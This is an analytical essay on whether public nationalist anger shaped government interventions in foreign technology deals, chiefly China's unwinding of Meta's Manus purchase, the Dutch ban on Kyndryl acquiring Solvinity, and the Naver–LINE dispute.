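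The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that authoritarian leaders can also use genuine public anger in negotiations by deciding how much of it to let people show. Street protests are dangerous for these leaders because they may turn against the government, and they become harder to stop the longer they last. If leaders allow protests anyway, a foreign government has reason to believe that they will not back down. If they prevent protests, they signal that they want a compromise. In 1999 the Chinese authorities let crowds besiege American diplomatic missions after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 they kept protesters off the streets after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

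Weiss later analysed five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found that their attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, perhaps especially among the young. Wang and Hsu (2025) note that authoritarian governments often influence opinion on foreign policy by tapping views that citizens already hold. A propaganda department may find it easier to amplify resentment of Japan than to create resentment of a country people rarely think about.

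Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares China's system of control to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates, which officials open through statements, state media and looser censorship. During a 72-day standoff with Indian troops in 2017, Chinese officials issued more than 20 statements and warned that the public's patience was running short. In 2020, after clashes on the same border killed dozens of soldiers, they tried to limit what the public learned about it. Officials gave the deadlier crisis less publicity, which suggests that public anger does not simply follow events.

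It is less clear that public anger strengthens China's bargaining position. After a wave of online threats in 2012, the Philippines returned to negotiations over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, and China soon controlled the reef. But when Chinese officials encouraged boycotts of South Korea over an American missile defence system in 2016, the South Korean government became more committed to the system, at least at first.

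Asia Society also ran a survey experiment in 2022 in 11 places, from India to New Zealand. Respondents read about a secret military standoff with China and said how their own government should respond. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public, and read about a threatening official statement, a wave of online warmongering or mass street protests. More than a third changed their minds, and more of them moved towards confrontation than away from it. Vietnamese respondents tended to treat online anger as a bluff but took street protests more seriously, as Weiss's theory would predict. But these were ordinary people reacting to an invented crisis, and a foreign minister might read the same signals differently.

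Other scholars think Chinese leaders have less control than this suggests. According to Fair Observer's *What the West Ignores About China's Digital Nationalism*, Florian Schneider argues that online nationalism has become a force policymakers must accommodate. Some Chinese academics agree. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* cites Li Suzhi, who says public opinion's influence on foreign policy is growing daily.

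Online nationalism seems to be driven partly by the public itself. University of Michigan's *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media* (2025) describes a study of more than 8 million posts and comments on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. Nationalistic messages from fans predicted more patriotic posts from celebrities, while celebrities' messages had little effect on fans. This finding may not apply to officials, who don't depend on fans for a living as celebrities do.

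It can be hard to tell whether public feeling is moving a government or the government is shaping public feeling, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. Chinese internet users turned against the French footballer Kylian Mbappé after an interview resurfaced in which he laughed about a picture of his face on a portrait of Mao Zedong. Within about two days, according to What's on Weibo, sponsors had dropped him, the state broadcaster had suspended Spanish league coverage, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had defended the anger. The users seem to have acted before the ministry. But the state had long treated jokes about Mao as unacceptable, and censorship kept many people following the dispute from learning what Mbappé had said.

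There is little recent research on whether online opinion changes Chinese foreign policy. In *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Chen (2025) compared three crises and analysed the tone of Weibo posts. Chen found that Beijing escalated in two highly visible crises, the 2020–2021 border conflict with India and US politician Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, but held back in a less visible one, a 2014 oil rig dispute with Vietnam. Chen concludes that a crisis's visibility predicts escalation better than its severity does.

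Chinese officials partly control how visible a crisis is. They may publicise the crises in which they already intend to escalate, which would produce the same pattern even if public opinion had no influence. Chen and Asia Society also disagree about the India conflict, which Chen counts as highly visible and Asia Society describes as hushed up, although they may be referring to different months.

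The Pelosi visit also shows the limits of public pressure. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times* with nearly 25 million Weibo followers, suggested that China could shoot down American military planes escorting her, but the government did not do so. What's on Weibo's *Chairman Rabbit vs Hu Xijin* describes how another nationalist blogger then attacked Hu for raising expectations that made the official response look weak. Public anger that goes further than official policy can evidently embarrass Chinese leaders, but there is much less evidence that it changes their decisions. Most of these cases concern territory and military force, which stir deeper feelings than the ownership of a software company, so public feeling probably constrains officials less when they deal with companies.

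### Four tests for a particular decision

General theories can't establish why a government stopped one particular deal. For that, a researcher can ask four questions:

1. Did public anger come before the decision?
2. Do officials' documents or conduct show that the anger mattered?
3. Did similar deals that caused no anger go through?
4. Would officials' other motives have been enough to produce the same decision?

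Timing can mislead, because officials who expect an outcry may block a deal before anyone complains. A quiet public therefore doesn't prove that opinion had no influence. Comparisons with similar deals help, but good matches are rare. In the summer of the Danone rumour, the American fund Starwood bought Taittinger, owner of a famous champagne and a grand Paris hotel, without any fuss. The French government also let the New York Stock Exchange take control of Euronext, which included the Paris stock exchange. Callaghan and Lagneau-Ymonet (2012) studied why opponents of that merger failed even though they appealed to economic patriotism. These cases suggest that neither the foreign purchase of a French icon nor an appeal to patriotism automatically led the government to intervene.

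In an invented case, a foreign technology company wants to buy a local company whose AI software transcribes doctors' notes. The companies notify the government on 1 March. On 20 March the screening office recommends approval, provided patient data stays on servers inside the country. On 2 April a newspaper runs a hostile story, and 300,000 people sign a petition against the sale within two weeks. On 25 April the minister blocks the sale, citing the protection of patient data.

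The anger came after the office's recommendation but before the minister's decision, so the recommendation shows roughly what would have happened without the anger. If the office had already advised a ban on 20 March, the petition could not have caused that advice. But the dates don't show where the anger came from, and a local competitor that hoped to buy the company cheaply might have given the newspaper its story. In that case, the petition could still have influenced the minister, but it would have begun with an elite cue.

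The official reason is weak evidence of whether the petition changed the decision, since the law lets the minister cite security but not petitions. The internal file is more useful. Suppose it contains an email of 18 April in which an adviser warns that conditions on the sale "won't satisfy the petitioners", but no new security assessment after 20 March. That would strongly suggest that the petition changed the minister's mind, since the minister had learned nothing new about the risk.

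In the previous three years the office had cleared two purchases of hospital software companies by buyers from the same country. Both buyers agreed to keep patient data on domestic servers, and neither deal made the news. That suggests the uproar led to the refusal. But two deals are a small sample, and if relations between the countries had since collapsed, the minister might have refused an unpublicized deal too.

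Finally, the researcher considers other motives. Patient data is a serious concern, but it does not explain a ban by itself, because the government had twice accepted a remedy for it. The conclusion would be different if, on 10 April, the intelligence service had caught the buyer passing customers' data to its home government. The petition, the email and the earlier deals would all be the same, but the researcher could no longer say that public anger decided the matter, because the minister would have had enough reason to block the sale without any of them.

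Without that discovery, the best conclusion is that public anger probably turned a conditional approval into a ban. It did not cause the review, which was under way a month before the petition. If the researcher could not see the internal file, as is usual, the dates and the two earlier deals would still suggest that public anger led to the ban, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that the minister had judged the risk differently from the office.

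## Why did China undo Meta's purchase of Manus?

The order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus included no explanation, and no internal files have come to light that show whether public anger influenced it. But the timing and the long explanations in state media afterwards suggest that officials acted mainly to stop other AI companies from following Manus abroad. Public resentment made the order welcome in China but probably did not cause it.

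### From Wuhan to Meta

Xiao Hong, who leads Manus, started his first software company in Wuhan in about 2015. In 2022 his team set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers built the early version of Manus. A Chinese lawyer who reconstructed the case for Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that a sister company existed in Singapore from about 2023, but Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025.

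When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media and Wuhan's government called it "the next DeepSeek", after the Chinese lab whose models had just shaken American technology stocks. A month later the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which the US Treasury reportedly examined under its outbound investment rules. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) argues that Manus spent the following months remaking itself as a non-Chinese company to satisfy those rules. The founders said they had always meant to build an international business. Basing the company in Singapore also made it easier to use American models such as Claude.

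Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Of its roughly 120 employees in China, about 40 core engineers moved too and most of the others lost their jobs, according to Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the University of Technology Sydney. The company emptied its Chinese social media accounts, blocked users in China and dropped a Chinese version it had planned with Alibaba.

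Meta approached Manus that December, while Manus was raising money. *Manus第二季，浪子回头* ("Manus season two: the prodigal returns"), by 高 and 宋 (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, reports that only about ten days passed between first contact and signing. Manus announced the sale on 29 December. According to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

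On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law. In March, newspapers reported that two of the founders could not leave the country. China prohibited the purchase on 27 April. Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law.

### The unwinding

Meta had owned Manus for four months when China ordered the purchase undone. The day after the order, Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and that Tencent and other Chinese investors had already received their share of the price.

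In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Later that month The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) named Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund among the buyers. The buyers needed new money because the early investors had already passed the proceeds of the sale on to their own backers. Huxiu's *Manus 16个月* (2026), a Chinese chronology of the affair, adds that Tencent chose not to take control.

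Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its three founders back in charge. Its former shareholders paid Meta $2 billion, according to market sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). As part of the separation, Manus deleted data that some users had created since the sale. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million from Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. A Hong Kong listing will not start before 2027, according to a source in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

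The order returned the shares, but Huxiu observes that it could not take back what Meta had learned from running Manus inside its advertising business. The order also did not ruin Manus, whose daily revenue rose from $300,000 to nearly $1.5 million during three months of the dispute, according to 高 and 宋.

### How China claimed a company in Singapore

An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China first had to explain why the sale was foreign investment in China at all. The order does not say. Chambers reconstructs the argument in four steps:

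1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly".
2. The research, the founders and the first company were all in China, which gives the state a territorial link.
3. The order prohibits the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", not of shares in a particular company. That wording lets officials treat the Beijing company, the Singapore company, the engineers and the software as one continuous thing.
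4. The sale gave Meta control of that project, which put it among the deals that need a security review.

Neither Meta nor Manus filed. State media's legal expert, Shen Ziying, said that they should have done so.

The weak point in Beijing's legal theory is the link between Manus and Chinese territory. In December 2025 Manus said that its 105 employees worked in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. If past research in China is enough to establish the link, it is hard to say when a company stops being Chinese, and Chambers concedes that nobody can draw the line in advance. However, Meta's promise to end operations in China implies that Manus still had some there, and Beijing's officials never had to defend the theory in court, because the law allows no appeal. They also had practical power over the founders, who spent the following months in Beijing, and over Chinese investors such as Tencent.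 Singapore did not contest the outcome. In July it said that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to Caixin.

Chinese officials had other laws to choose from. In January the Ministry of Commerce mentioned rules on export controls, technology trade, data transfers, outbound investment and cross-border mergers. Some accounts treat these as grounds for the ban, but Chambers stresses that the government has publicly applied only the security review.

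Export controls would have been a less certain way to undo the purchase. China restricts exports of listed technologies, and lawyers quoted in Caixin's *Meta’s Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026) thought the list might cover the way Manus learns users' preferences. But the entry on AI interfaces covers only those designed for Chinese or minority languages, and Manus runs on Western language models. Even a proven breach would have concerned particular technologies, and Meta might have kept the company.

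One lawyer told Caixin that antitrust regulators could act if Meta gained decisive influence over Manus and this affected China's market for AI services. The effect on that market would have been hard to show because Manus had shut out Chinese users.

A security review avoids both difficulties because it covers the whole transaction and can reverse a completed deal. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave this as the reason for choosing a review, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. The office also did not have to publish its evidence. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of a security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

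### What the Chinese public said

Nobody seems to have polled the Chinese public about Manus. The evidence is press commentary and observers' summaries of posts on online platforms where censors remove some views. It can show which opinions circulated and when, but not how common they were.

Complaints began with the move to Singapore. On 11 July 2025 the Chinese technology commentary *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (San Yan Pro, 2025) objected that "products born in China are not available in China". San Yan Pro doubted that outside restrictions explained everything, since Manus had also given up its partnership with Alibaba. Xiao had written the day before that he hoped to prove what a founder born in China could do with a global product. Three days later Tiger Sniff's *Insiders say that everything is normal for Manus* (2025) quoted a source who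 said "the company has not fled", so others were evidently accusing it of fleeing. Some of this criticism was nationalist, but some concerned the layoffs, which would have angered people even if the company had moved to Shanghai.

The sale divided opinion. Reportify's *Meta's multibillion Manus buyout draws plaudits* describes both excitement in Chinese technology circles, where some saw a new way for founders to cash out, and unease about an exodus. On 7 January 2026, the Internet Governance Project also described investors who admired the deal and commentators who accused Manus of "running away", and the Ministry of Commerce commented the next day.

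The ministry's statement then set off a wave of mockery. According to 高 and 宋, people repeated jokes about opening the champagne too early and about $2 billion vanishing overnight, and far more people joined in than had ever used Manus.

CCTV and the *Global Times* published commentaries on the day of the April order. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* opens by acknowledging that some people found the ban only reasonable while others read it as a major signal to AI companies. Geopolitechs reports that many internet users saw the ban as a justified correction, and that some enjoyed watching the deal collapse. It attributes to them almost exactly the arguments that state media made, about "actual control" and the Chinese origin of the technology, talent and data. Users may have taken these arguments from state media, which would make them a result of elite cues, or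 Geopolitechs may have summarised looser complaints in official language.

| Date | Public reaction | Official step |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Manus attracts wide attention | State media and Wuhan's government praise it |
| July 2025 | Complaints about layoffs, the block on Chinese users and "fleeing" | None announced |
| 29 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 | Admiration among investors, accusations of "running away" | None announced |
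| 8 January 2026 | Mockery of the founders follows | Ministry of Commerce announces an assessment |
| 27 April 2026 | Approval and some gloating follow | NDRC prohibits the deal and state media defend the order |

*Sources: Internet Governance Project; San Yan Pro; Tiger Sniff; Reportify; 高 and 宋; Geopolitechs; Chambers.*

### Did the anger matter?

Criticism of Manus began more than nine months before the government's decision. But officials announced nothing in response to the July complaints, then acted ten days after the sale. The accusation that Manus had run away was already old by then, but now an American company owned it. Officials may have been watching quietly since July, and the renewed criticism around New Year may have hurried them. Still, the sale explains the timing much better than the criticism does.

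No published document mentions public opinion, and officials did not act as if they were trying to satisfy an angry public. They kept the order to one line, and when reporters asked about the founders' travel, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the matter. State media spoke mostly to companies and investors. Wong reports in *Is China's Manus block a warning for other AI firms* that state media urged AI firms to "go global when ready" and denied that the ban restricted foreign investment. Chinese officials can publicise a dispute when they want to display public anger, as the 2017 border crisis with India showed.

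Few cases are comparable because the ban was the first of its kind. The closest is Manus itself in July 2025, when there was criticism but no sale, and officials took no visible action. Beijing also made no public objection when Benchmark invested in Manus that April, but Benchmark did not gain control, and there was no outcry that could have influenced officials.

Gordon compares the ban with two earlier interventions. In 2020 officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised regulators. In 2021 they investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Gordon says officials intervened in both cases because the companies had criticised or ignored regulators, and does not mention public anger as a reason.

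### The other motives

State media most often cited the loss of technology and staff. Shen listed three risks: foreign control of key algorithms, the loss of the research team's skills, and the transfer of sensitive Chinese data abroad. Yet Manus does not build its own language model. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, describes it as a framework that runs on top of Western ones. Zhang thinks regulators could still see a core asset in what Manus calls context engineering, the software that feeds a model information, sets its goals, carries out the steps and improves as people use it. Gordon doubts that the company was especially strategic. The timing also suggests that this was not the main motive, since the engineers and much of the technology left China in mid-2025 and the government announced no action for half a year.

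Deterrence is a better explanation. Yuyuan Tantian complained that Manus had grown on Chinese resources, repackaged itself as Singaporean and then sold itself to foreigners, a practice Asia Times calls "Singapore washing". Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Ministry of Commerce, told CCTV that more companies might do the same if the government left such practices unchecked. These explanations came after the order, when officials had reason to present it as principled. But Zhang had written on 15 January, more than three months earlier, that Beijing was determined to manage the precedent even if the technology turned out not to be critical.

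The warning seems to have reached founders. Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026) reported the day after the order that entrepreneurs with ties to both countries were already rethinking their plans. But the warning may backfire, as Gordon notes, if founders set up abroad from the start, before they have any research in China for Beijing to claim.

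The evidence that China undid the purchase for bargaining leverage is mostly timing, which the ordinary review procedure explains just as well. Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened*, pointed out that the order came weeks before a meeting between Trump and Xi, and Trump's welcome ceremony in Beijing took place 17 days after the order. Nobody outside the government knows when the security review began, but if it began around the time of the ministry's January statement, the order came about 70 working days later, during the third and longest stage. The first two stages can take 45 working days.

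The order also gave China little to bargain with. Geopolitechs found that neither the White House nor Congress had commented on it, perhaps because some American security officials disliked the deal too. If Beijing had been using Manus as a bargaining chip, one would expect it to relent after the summit, but it did not, and Meta and Manus continued to separate through the summer.

Officials would probably have blocked the sale even if no one had complained online. They had a strong reason to avoid the precedent it would set, and the complaints were mixed and led to no visible action until an American company bought Manus. Public feeling may have played a smaller part by assuring officials that the ban would be popular with everyone except investors and founders.

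Deterrence is harder to separate from nationalist sentiment among the officials themselves. The government had praised Manus before the company deleted its Chinese accounts, so officials may have wanted to discourage imitators, punish disloyalty, or both. The order to undo the purchase would fit any of these motives.

### American money in ByteDance and Moonshot AI

Days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment in a funding round. Gordon, who summarises the report, adds that ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi language model, had already received warnings.

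The NDRC disputed the general idea. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes its spokesman Li Chao as saying, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment." His statement is consistent with most of what Bloomberg described, because the government could require firms to seek approval, or warn them privately, without requiring them to refuse investment. The warnings are therefore plausible, but the evidence for them is one news organisation's report, and the approval rule was a proposal when Bloomberg described it.

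If the report is accurate, it weakens the case for public anger as a cause. Nobody has described a popular campaign against Moonshot's American shareholders, yet officials stepped in there too. The Manus case suggests why. Benchmark's investment brought Manus under American rules that gave it a reason to stop being Chinese, and eight months later Meta owned it. Requiring approval at the funding stage would let Beijing stop that sequence at the start instead of unwinding a finished sale. Moonshot also trains its own models, so its case is closer than Manus's to that of a frontier lab.

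### The H20 chip

Chinese leaders' feelings, rather than the public's, reportedly shaped China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Nvidia designed the AI chip for China, reducing its performance to fit American export limits. Washington halted sales in April and allowed them again in July. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In August the *Financial Times* reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

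The timing is consistent with Lutnick's insult having prompted the guidance. He spoke in mid-July, and at the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied. But the evidence for that link comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to act. It wanted customers for domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and some American lawmakers were proposing that exported chips should report their location, which would worry any foreign buyer. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip as well. A general policy of relying on Chinese suppliers explains that better than one television interview does.

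Lutnick's remark may have brought the guidance forward or made it harsher. But the reports concern the pride of a few leaders rather than a public demand, so the episode is not evidence of bottom-up pressure. It also differs from the Manus case because the government can discourage chip purchases with a few private conversations, whereas the Manus order had to reverse a completed sale.

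## Did public anger decide the Dutch and South Korean disputes over foreign control?

Dutch and South Korean citizens can sue ministers, sign petitions and vote governments out, so the effects of public anger are easier to trace there than in China. In both countries it pushed politicians to take a position on a foreign company, but it is less certain that it decided the outcome. The Dutch screening office had its own reasons to oppose an American purchase of the cloud company Solvinity. In the Korean dispute over the messaging app LINE, the owners' failure to agree on a sale may have mattered as much as the outcry.

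### The bid for Solvinity

Solvinity, based in Amsterdam, runs the platform behind DigiD, the login that people in the Netherlands use for tax, benefits, immigration and hospital records. It also carries much of the communication within the justice system. On 5 November 2025 news broke that Kyndryl, an IT services company spun off from IBM, planned to buy Solvinity for about €100 million. The news surprised the cabinet, but Techzine, a technology news site, recalls little public reaction at first and admits that its own journalists didn't expect a controversy.

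According to *Kyndryl/Solvinity* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Houthoff, the companies had not planned to notify the Dutch screening bureau, the BTI. They argued that the purchase would change nothing because Kyndryl already had influence in the Dutch telecoms sector through its work for the Ministry of Defence. The BTI disagreed when they consulted it, and Kyndryl filed on 21 November. The review therefore began before any large campaign against the sale.

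That campaign began with journalists, scientists and privacy advocates. In January 2026, Eric Smit, who co-founded the investigative platform The Firewall, joined the foundation Privacy First and others in asking the BTI and the economics minister to stop the sale and recognise them as interested parties. When they received no reply, they applied to a court on 23 January to make the minister answer within 48 hours, because they feared an approval could become final before they learned of it (Privacy First, 2026). They served the minister with a notice of default in March, and their case reached a hearing in Rotterdam in May.

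By then the opposition had spread far beyond this group. The citizens' movement De Goede Zaak collected more than 200,000 signatures against the sale. In April parliament demanded that the government take DigiD away from Solvinity before any takeover. Kyndryl's representatives came to parliament to reassure members but could promise only that the company would do its best to protect the data, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026).

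Critics feared that Washington might obtain Dutch citizens' records, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if the servers are abroad. They also feared that Washington might order Kyndryl to switch DigiD off. Solvinity replied that it only regulated access to government websites and did not store the agencies' data, according to Dutch News' *Solvinity appeals against Dutch government’s ban on US takeover* (2026).

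### What the regulators cleared in February

In February 2026, only the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), cleared the deal, and the BTI's review was still running. CSIS writes that Dutch regulators reviewed and cleared it that month, which makes the ban in May look like a reversal under pressure. ACM concluded on 26 February that public bodies would still have enough Dutch and European providers to choose from. Government customers had told ACM that they feared American interference, but it may judge only competition and found that this fear was unrelated to competition. It passed its findings to the BTI.

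The BTI also applied a different test from the one used in most Dutch reviews, which assess risks to national security under a general screening law. It reviewed the Solvinity purchase under the Telecommunications Act, where the test is whether a purchase could threaten "the public interest". The minister must show that the buyer would gain relevant influence in the telecoms sector and has certain risk characteristics, such as close ties to a foreign state.

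Other parts of the government did send mixed signals. Logius, the agency responsible for DigiD, considered the risk of American intervention acceptable, and the interior ministry's Eric van der Burg repeated that view. Logius's chief privacy officer, Pieter van Oordt, who became known as the DigiD whistleblower, was still trying to change the government's handling of the case after his suspension. The government also extended Solvinity's DigiD contract by two years because it thought switching before August 2026 would be unsafe. Yet the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2026) had told parliament in a letter of 10 February that, in the state lawyer's opinion, American law would apply to Solvinity if Kyndryl owned it.

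### "Country-neutral" reasons and the charge of politics

On 25 May the state secretary, Willemijn Aerdts, banned the purchase on the BTI's advice. She told parliament that she had serious indications that the companies were about to complete the deal (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2026), although the government had assured parliament in February that the companies would wait for both reviews. Joe Popolo, the American ambassador, complained that the cabinet had acted without time for a full evaluation, and suggested that others could see the ban as a "non-tariff barrier", a term President Trump has used to justify tariffs. The BTI had held the file for 185 days. Its investigations take about 45 days on average, but complex ones often take more than 120, and the longest took 309.

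Aerdts called the review "country-neutral" and stressed how much the Netherlands valued American technology companies. Kyndryl blamed "the politicization of this process" in its *Media statement* (2026). These positions do not directly contradict each other. The legal test applies to every investor, but the buyer's nationality still helped decide the case. Kyndryl failed the test partly because American law gives the United States influence over the company. A buyer from a country without such laws might have passed.

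Solvinity, the company behind DigiD, was already under foreign control when the row began. Its majority shareholder is a Luxembourg company that belongs to Vitruvian, a British investment firm. The campaign aimed to keep Solvinity out of American hands rather than return it to Dutch ownership. "Nationalist sentiment" is a slightly awkward name for this feeling, since many opponents would probably have accepted a European buyer. In June the cabinet decided to let only a European company operate DigiD in future.

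Solvinity and its majority shareholder asked a judge in Rotterdam to suspend the ban, and he refused on 14 July. News reports that the court had confirmed the ban overstate his ruling. The law firm Loyens & Loeff explains that he refused mainly because the companies could wait for the ministry's own review without irreversible harm. He did hold that the law allowed a ban and that Aerdts could reasonably see a threat. Privacy First's *Court upholds ban on US takeover of DigiD provider Solvinity* quotes his reasoning that even a limited risk could be unacceptable when the consequences were so serious, particularly because American authorities could order Kyndryl to keep a request secret.

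But the judge also told Aerdts to examine milder measures, such as encrypting all the data and giving the key to the government or a third party, so that Kyndryl would have no readable data to hand over. He criticised her for withholding too much information from the campaigners and made her pay the legal costs.

Kyndryl gave up the purchase, and its financial filings in August already described it in the past tense. Monterie (2026) reports in *Kyndryl accepteert verbod op overname van Solvinity* that Aerdts upheld the ban on 13 October after further research, and that Kyndryl accepted it. Solvinity's owners did not accept it, and on 3 December Aerdts told parliament that they had appealed.

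### How much the petition mattered

The evidence on timing, the first of the four tests for a particular decision, is ambiguous. The petition and parliament's demands came after the review had started but before the ban, and the date of the BTI's advice is not public. If the BTI had settled on a ban by February, the later protests could only have made Aerdts more determined, but if it decided in May, it did so during a national argument.

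Officials' statements reveal little about whether public anger stopped the sale. The February letter acknowledged that the sale had caused much public and political discussion, and in June the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs cited public and parliamentary attention as the reason for keeping parliament informed. Neither letter gives public attention as a reason for stopping the sale, but that omission is weak evidence either way. De Goede Zaak correctly says the ban came "after a period of strong public pressure", but this establishes only the order of events, and the movement has an interest in taking credit.

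The BTI had blocked nothing in 2025, and the ban on Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity was the first under the telecoms rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl’s Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026). The purchase that provoked the loudest protest was also the one that failed. But Solvinity handles unusually sensitive data, and Aerdts said she did not expect another such case soon. Because similar deals are hard to find, we can't tell whether public anger or the sensitivity of the data led to the ban.

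The security motive alone might have been enough to bring about the ban. The state's lawyer had identified the legal exposure in February, before parliament demanded the removal of DigiD, and an autumn review of the ban reached the same result. But the ministry was reviewing its own decision, so the review is not independent evidence. Logius had also looked at the same American laws and found the risk tolerable. Michiel Steltman, an independent IT expert, told Techzine that the ban looked like "a political gesture". He suspected that the government had used its powers as a regulator because, as a customer, it found it hard to switch provider under public pressure.

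Security officials would probably have demanded at least strict conditions whatever the public thought, but the outcry probably made it much harder to accept conditions instead of a ban. A minister who approved the sale with an encryption scheme would have had to defend it to 200,000 petitioners and a hostile parliament. The appeal may reveal whether the BTI seriously considered such a scheme before it advised a ban. If the BTI rejected encryption on technical grounds, the petition probably made little difference.

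### LINE and Naver

The Korean dispute concerned a company that already had a foreign owner. LINE is Japan's dominant messaging app, with more than 90 million users, and many Japanese local governments use it to reach residents. A Japanese subsidiary of Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, launched the app in 2011. Its operator, LY Corporation, now belongs mainly to a holding company owned equally by Naver and the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank.

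In late 2023 LY disclosed that attackers had reached its systems through a contractor of Naver's cloud business and taken several hundred thousand records. In March 2024 Japan's communications ministry issued administrative guidance, which has no legal force but which Japanese companies rarely ignore. It told LY to reduce its technical dependence on Naver and rethink their capital ties, because the ministry doubted that LY could properly supervise a contractor that was also its part-owner. In April the ministry judged LY's first answer inadequate and repeated the guidance.

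Japanese public anger is not needed to explain why the ministry's guidance was firmer in 2024 than in 2021. In 2021 Japanese newspapers revealed that engineers in China had been able to see LINE users' data, and that the company stored some of it in South Korea. The ministry issued guidance then too, but did not ask for a change of ownership. By 2024 the company had had a second serious failure, and Japan had passed an economic security law. Those two changes are enough to explain firmer guidance, although questioning a shareholder over a data leak was still unusual.

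In South Korea the guidance attracted little notice until late April and early May, when it became clear that SoftBank might buy Naver out. On 8 May LY's chief executive said that the company had asked for a change in the capital relationship, and the only Korean director was leaving the board. Two days later Naver said it was considering every option, including a sale. Few Koreans use LINE, since almost everyone there uses its rival KakaoTalk, but many resented that Japan seemed to be taking one of the few Korean internet products to have succeeded abroad. Naver's union also opposed a sale, out of concern for the jobs of LINE's staff in South Korea.

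South Korea's opposition linked the dispute over LINE to Japan's colonial rule of Korea. Lee Jae-myung, who led the Democratic Party, pointed out that Japan's communications minister was a descendant of Ito Hirobumi, who imposed a Japanese protectorate on Korea in 1905. Lee compared the loss of LINE to the seizure of Korean territory. Cho Kuk, the leader of a smaller opposition party, travelled to Dokdo, islands that both countries claim. Both men were attacking President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had made reconciliation with Japan a major part of his foreign policy and whose party had just lost a parliamentary election heavily.

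On 13 May the presidential office promised to give Naver all the help it needed and to respond firmly to any unfair treatment. It also warned that political framing that stirred up anti-Japanese feeling harmed the national interest. The next day it said that LY's response to Tokyo, due by 1 July, would not include a sale of Naver's shares. At a meeting later that month, the Japanese prime minister, Kishida Fumio, told Yoon that the guidance did not require a sale. LY reported in July that a change of ownership would be difficult in the short term, and the ministry accepted its other security measures. Naver still held its half of the holding company in 2025.

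The pledge is one of the better examples of a government responding to public feeling, because it came shortly after the anger and officials addressed that anger directly. The government had already been consulting Naver and would probably have defended it anyway, but more quietly, since it did not want a quarrel with Tokyo. In the same statement, it tried to satisfy public demand and to dampen it by warning about anti-Japanese framing. Opposition politicians had clearly fed the demand too. Lee himself pursued friendly relations with Japan after he became president in June 2025.

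It is harder to say whether public anger saved Naver's stake. Japanese officials may have softened because a forced sale would have damaged a South Korean president they wanted to keep as a partner. But a sale could easily have failed without any protests, because the guidance was never a legal order, the stake was worth billions of dollars, and SoftBank and Naver had not agreed on terms.

### Nexperia

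The Dutch state intervened far more forcefully in another technology company before most citizens had heard of the dispute. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that cars and household appliances need in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, then the economics minister, invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act so that he could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive would move production and know-how out of Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put an administrator in control of nearly all the shares. The public learned of Karremans's order only on 12 October.

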